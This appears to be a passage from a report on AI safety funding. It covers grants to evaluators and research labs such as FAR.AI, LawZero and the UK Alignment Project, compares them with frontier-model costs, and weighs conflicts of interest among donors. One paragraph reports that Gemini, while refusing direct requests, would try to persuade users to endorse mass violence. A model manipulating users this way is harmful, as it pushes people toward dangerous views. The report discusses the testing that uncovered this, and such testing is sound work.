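| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people, for the EU's AI Office |
| Future Matters, Berlin | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 AI and biosecurity organisations |
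| Apart Research | $200,000 | Six months of manipulation tests for the AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, UK | $100,000 | Polling and media work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of comparable test results |

The first and third grants paid for tests that the AI Office needed before it could start issuing fines in August. Founders Pledge says the Office had the mandate but not the capacity to do this work, and that the non-profits helping it were short of money. Private donors were therefore paying to help prepare the EU's own regulator. The amounts are tiny next to the EU's budget, so the Commission could easily have paid for the tests itself.

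### Training people

Training programmes get some of the same money. In January 2025, Coefficient Giving recommended £845,790 for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes the wider programme that funds such work.

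Money for training officials is harder to find. Coefficient Giving's governance call allowed proposals for courses and fellowships to help people in government understand advanced AI, and Astralis wanted projects to bring more people into the field, but neither set aside money for civil servants. A small state that wants its own testing institute may have to train staff at its own expense, then compete for them with employers like Resolution.

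### LawZero's funders

LawZero had raised more than $35 million by the time it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation in 2025. Time reported that its first donors included the investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. At the launch in June 2025, Bengio told Axios that the first $30 million would last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On that estimate, the money would run out around the end of 2026.

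The Canadian government may take over as LawZero's main funder. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported in February 2026 that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", with no amount specified. The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety* cites an unnamed source who said the two sides were discussing more than $100 million. That would be nearly three times what LawZero had raised from donors, but the figure is unconfirmed, and a letter of intent does not oblige the government to pay.

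LawZero also won one of the Alignment Project's first grants. Applications were open from 30 July to 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to tell applicants a week later whether they had passed the first stage, according to its *How to apply* guide. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Its staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101.

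The shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and chose 60, so about one applicant in 13 succeeded. AISI announced the awards in February 2026, five months after the deadline.

The grant supports work on Scientist AI. LawZero is building a system that records where web data comes from and how far to trust it, so that a model can learn to separate facts from opinions. It also wants the part of Scientist AI that proposes hypotheses to communicate in ordinary language with the part that checks them, which should let people follow the reasoning.

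AISI's announcement describes what LawZero intends to build and is not evidence that the design works. Better evidence would be a published experiment in which the checker detected false claims that an ordinary model accepted, or in which people found deception in the written exchanges. The announcement does not give the size of the grant, but the programme's limit was £1 million, less than 4% of what LawZero had already raised. AISI's technical advice and endorsement may therefore have been worth as much to LawZero as the money.

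FAR.AI's work had a clearer result. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would try to persuade a user to endorse it. Founders Pledge says that Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is good evidence that independent testing can lead to changes in a frontier model, but it doesn't show what the $500,000 grant achieved, because Google made the change before FAR.AI got the money.

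### The cost next to a frontier model

Leicht's $500 billion estimate for a joint frontier model works out at about $14 million an hour for four years. At that rate, the project would spend as much as each of these funders in the following times:

| | Amount | Time to spend the same sum |
|---|---|---|
| Astralis Foundation's middle-powers call | $10 million | 42 minutes |
| LawZero, raised by 2025 | $35 million | 2.5 hours |
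| Alignment Project | $36 million | 2.5 hours |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | 11 hours |
| Public money on offer for EU gigafactories | $12 billion | 35 days |

Safety work can be worthwhile without matching these costs. A policy paper costs a few salaries, and one good test can expose a flaw in a model that cost billions to train. But technical research gets expensive when it needs large experiments. Resolution expects to have only 40 to 80 staff in two years, and computing is one of the two reasons it might need the last $52 million of its grant.

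The gap also reflects political priorities. The public money the EU is offering for gigafactories could pay for more than 300 funds the size of the Alignment Project, so European governments could afford to support much more safety research. A shortage of qualified researchers may limit them more than money does, though the Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications.

### Independence

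OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. AISI also tests OpenAI's models and depends on the company for early access to them. An institute in this position might hesitate to publish a damaging result, even if nobody at the company asks it to hold back. When the contribution was announced, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) noted questions about Britain's digital sovereignty.

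There are some safeguards against OpenAI's influence. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the contribution at $7.5 million, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers it. OpenAI says its money does not influence how AISI selects projects and only increases the number of vetted projects AISI can fund. The contribution came after first-round applications had closed, so OpenAI could not have used it to change what AISI asked for in that round.

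That protection would be weaker in a later round, because AISI would choose the topics knowing who might pay for them. Researchers hoping for another grant or a job might also avoid subjects that embarrass a donor. This could happen without AISI or OpenAI intending it. It is somewhat reassuring that AISI named models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its August incident report while both companies were supporting the fund.

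The AI Safety Fund pays for independent evaluations of frontier models. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally administered it, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the donor companies founded, has managed the fund directly since then. This change removed a safeguard, because the industry now helps choose and pay some of its own evaluators. The Forum could reduce this conflict of interest by letting an outside panel make the awards and publish its reasons.

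The same people and donors also appear in several places. Schmidt Sciences supports the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund and LawZero, and Tallinn has given to the AI Safety Fund and LawZero. Bengio founded LawZero and advises both Astralis and the Alignment Project, which gave LawZero a grant. Neither British announcement states whether he withdrew from discussion of LawZero's application, or whether the advisory board helped choose projects. The expert reviewers may have judged the proposal entirely on its merits, but a published rule on conflicts of interest would let outsiders check.

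American charities create a different kind of dependence. When a charity in California changes how it uses its staff's time, it can end a funding call that researchers in a dozen countries were relying on. American money also makes it easy for opponents to argue that advocates in Europe or Asia speak for foreign donors, even when those advocates are defending a domestic interest. The European AI & Society Fund reduces the first problem by pooling money from 18 funders, including a Dutch lottery foundation and American donors such as Hewlett, so its work can continue if one of them withdraws.

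Public money would help most with work that companies have reason to avoid, such as tests that might delay a profitable release. But it is not always steadier than private money, as the Alignment Project's missing second round shows. A government that wanted independent research to last could promise several years' funding in advance and let reviewers who work for neither ministers nor developers choose the projects.
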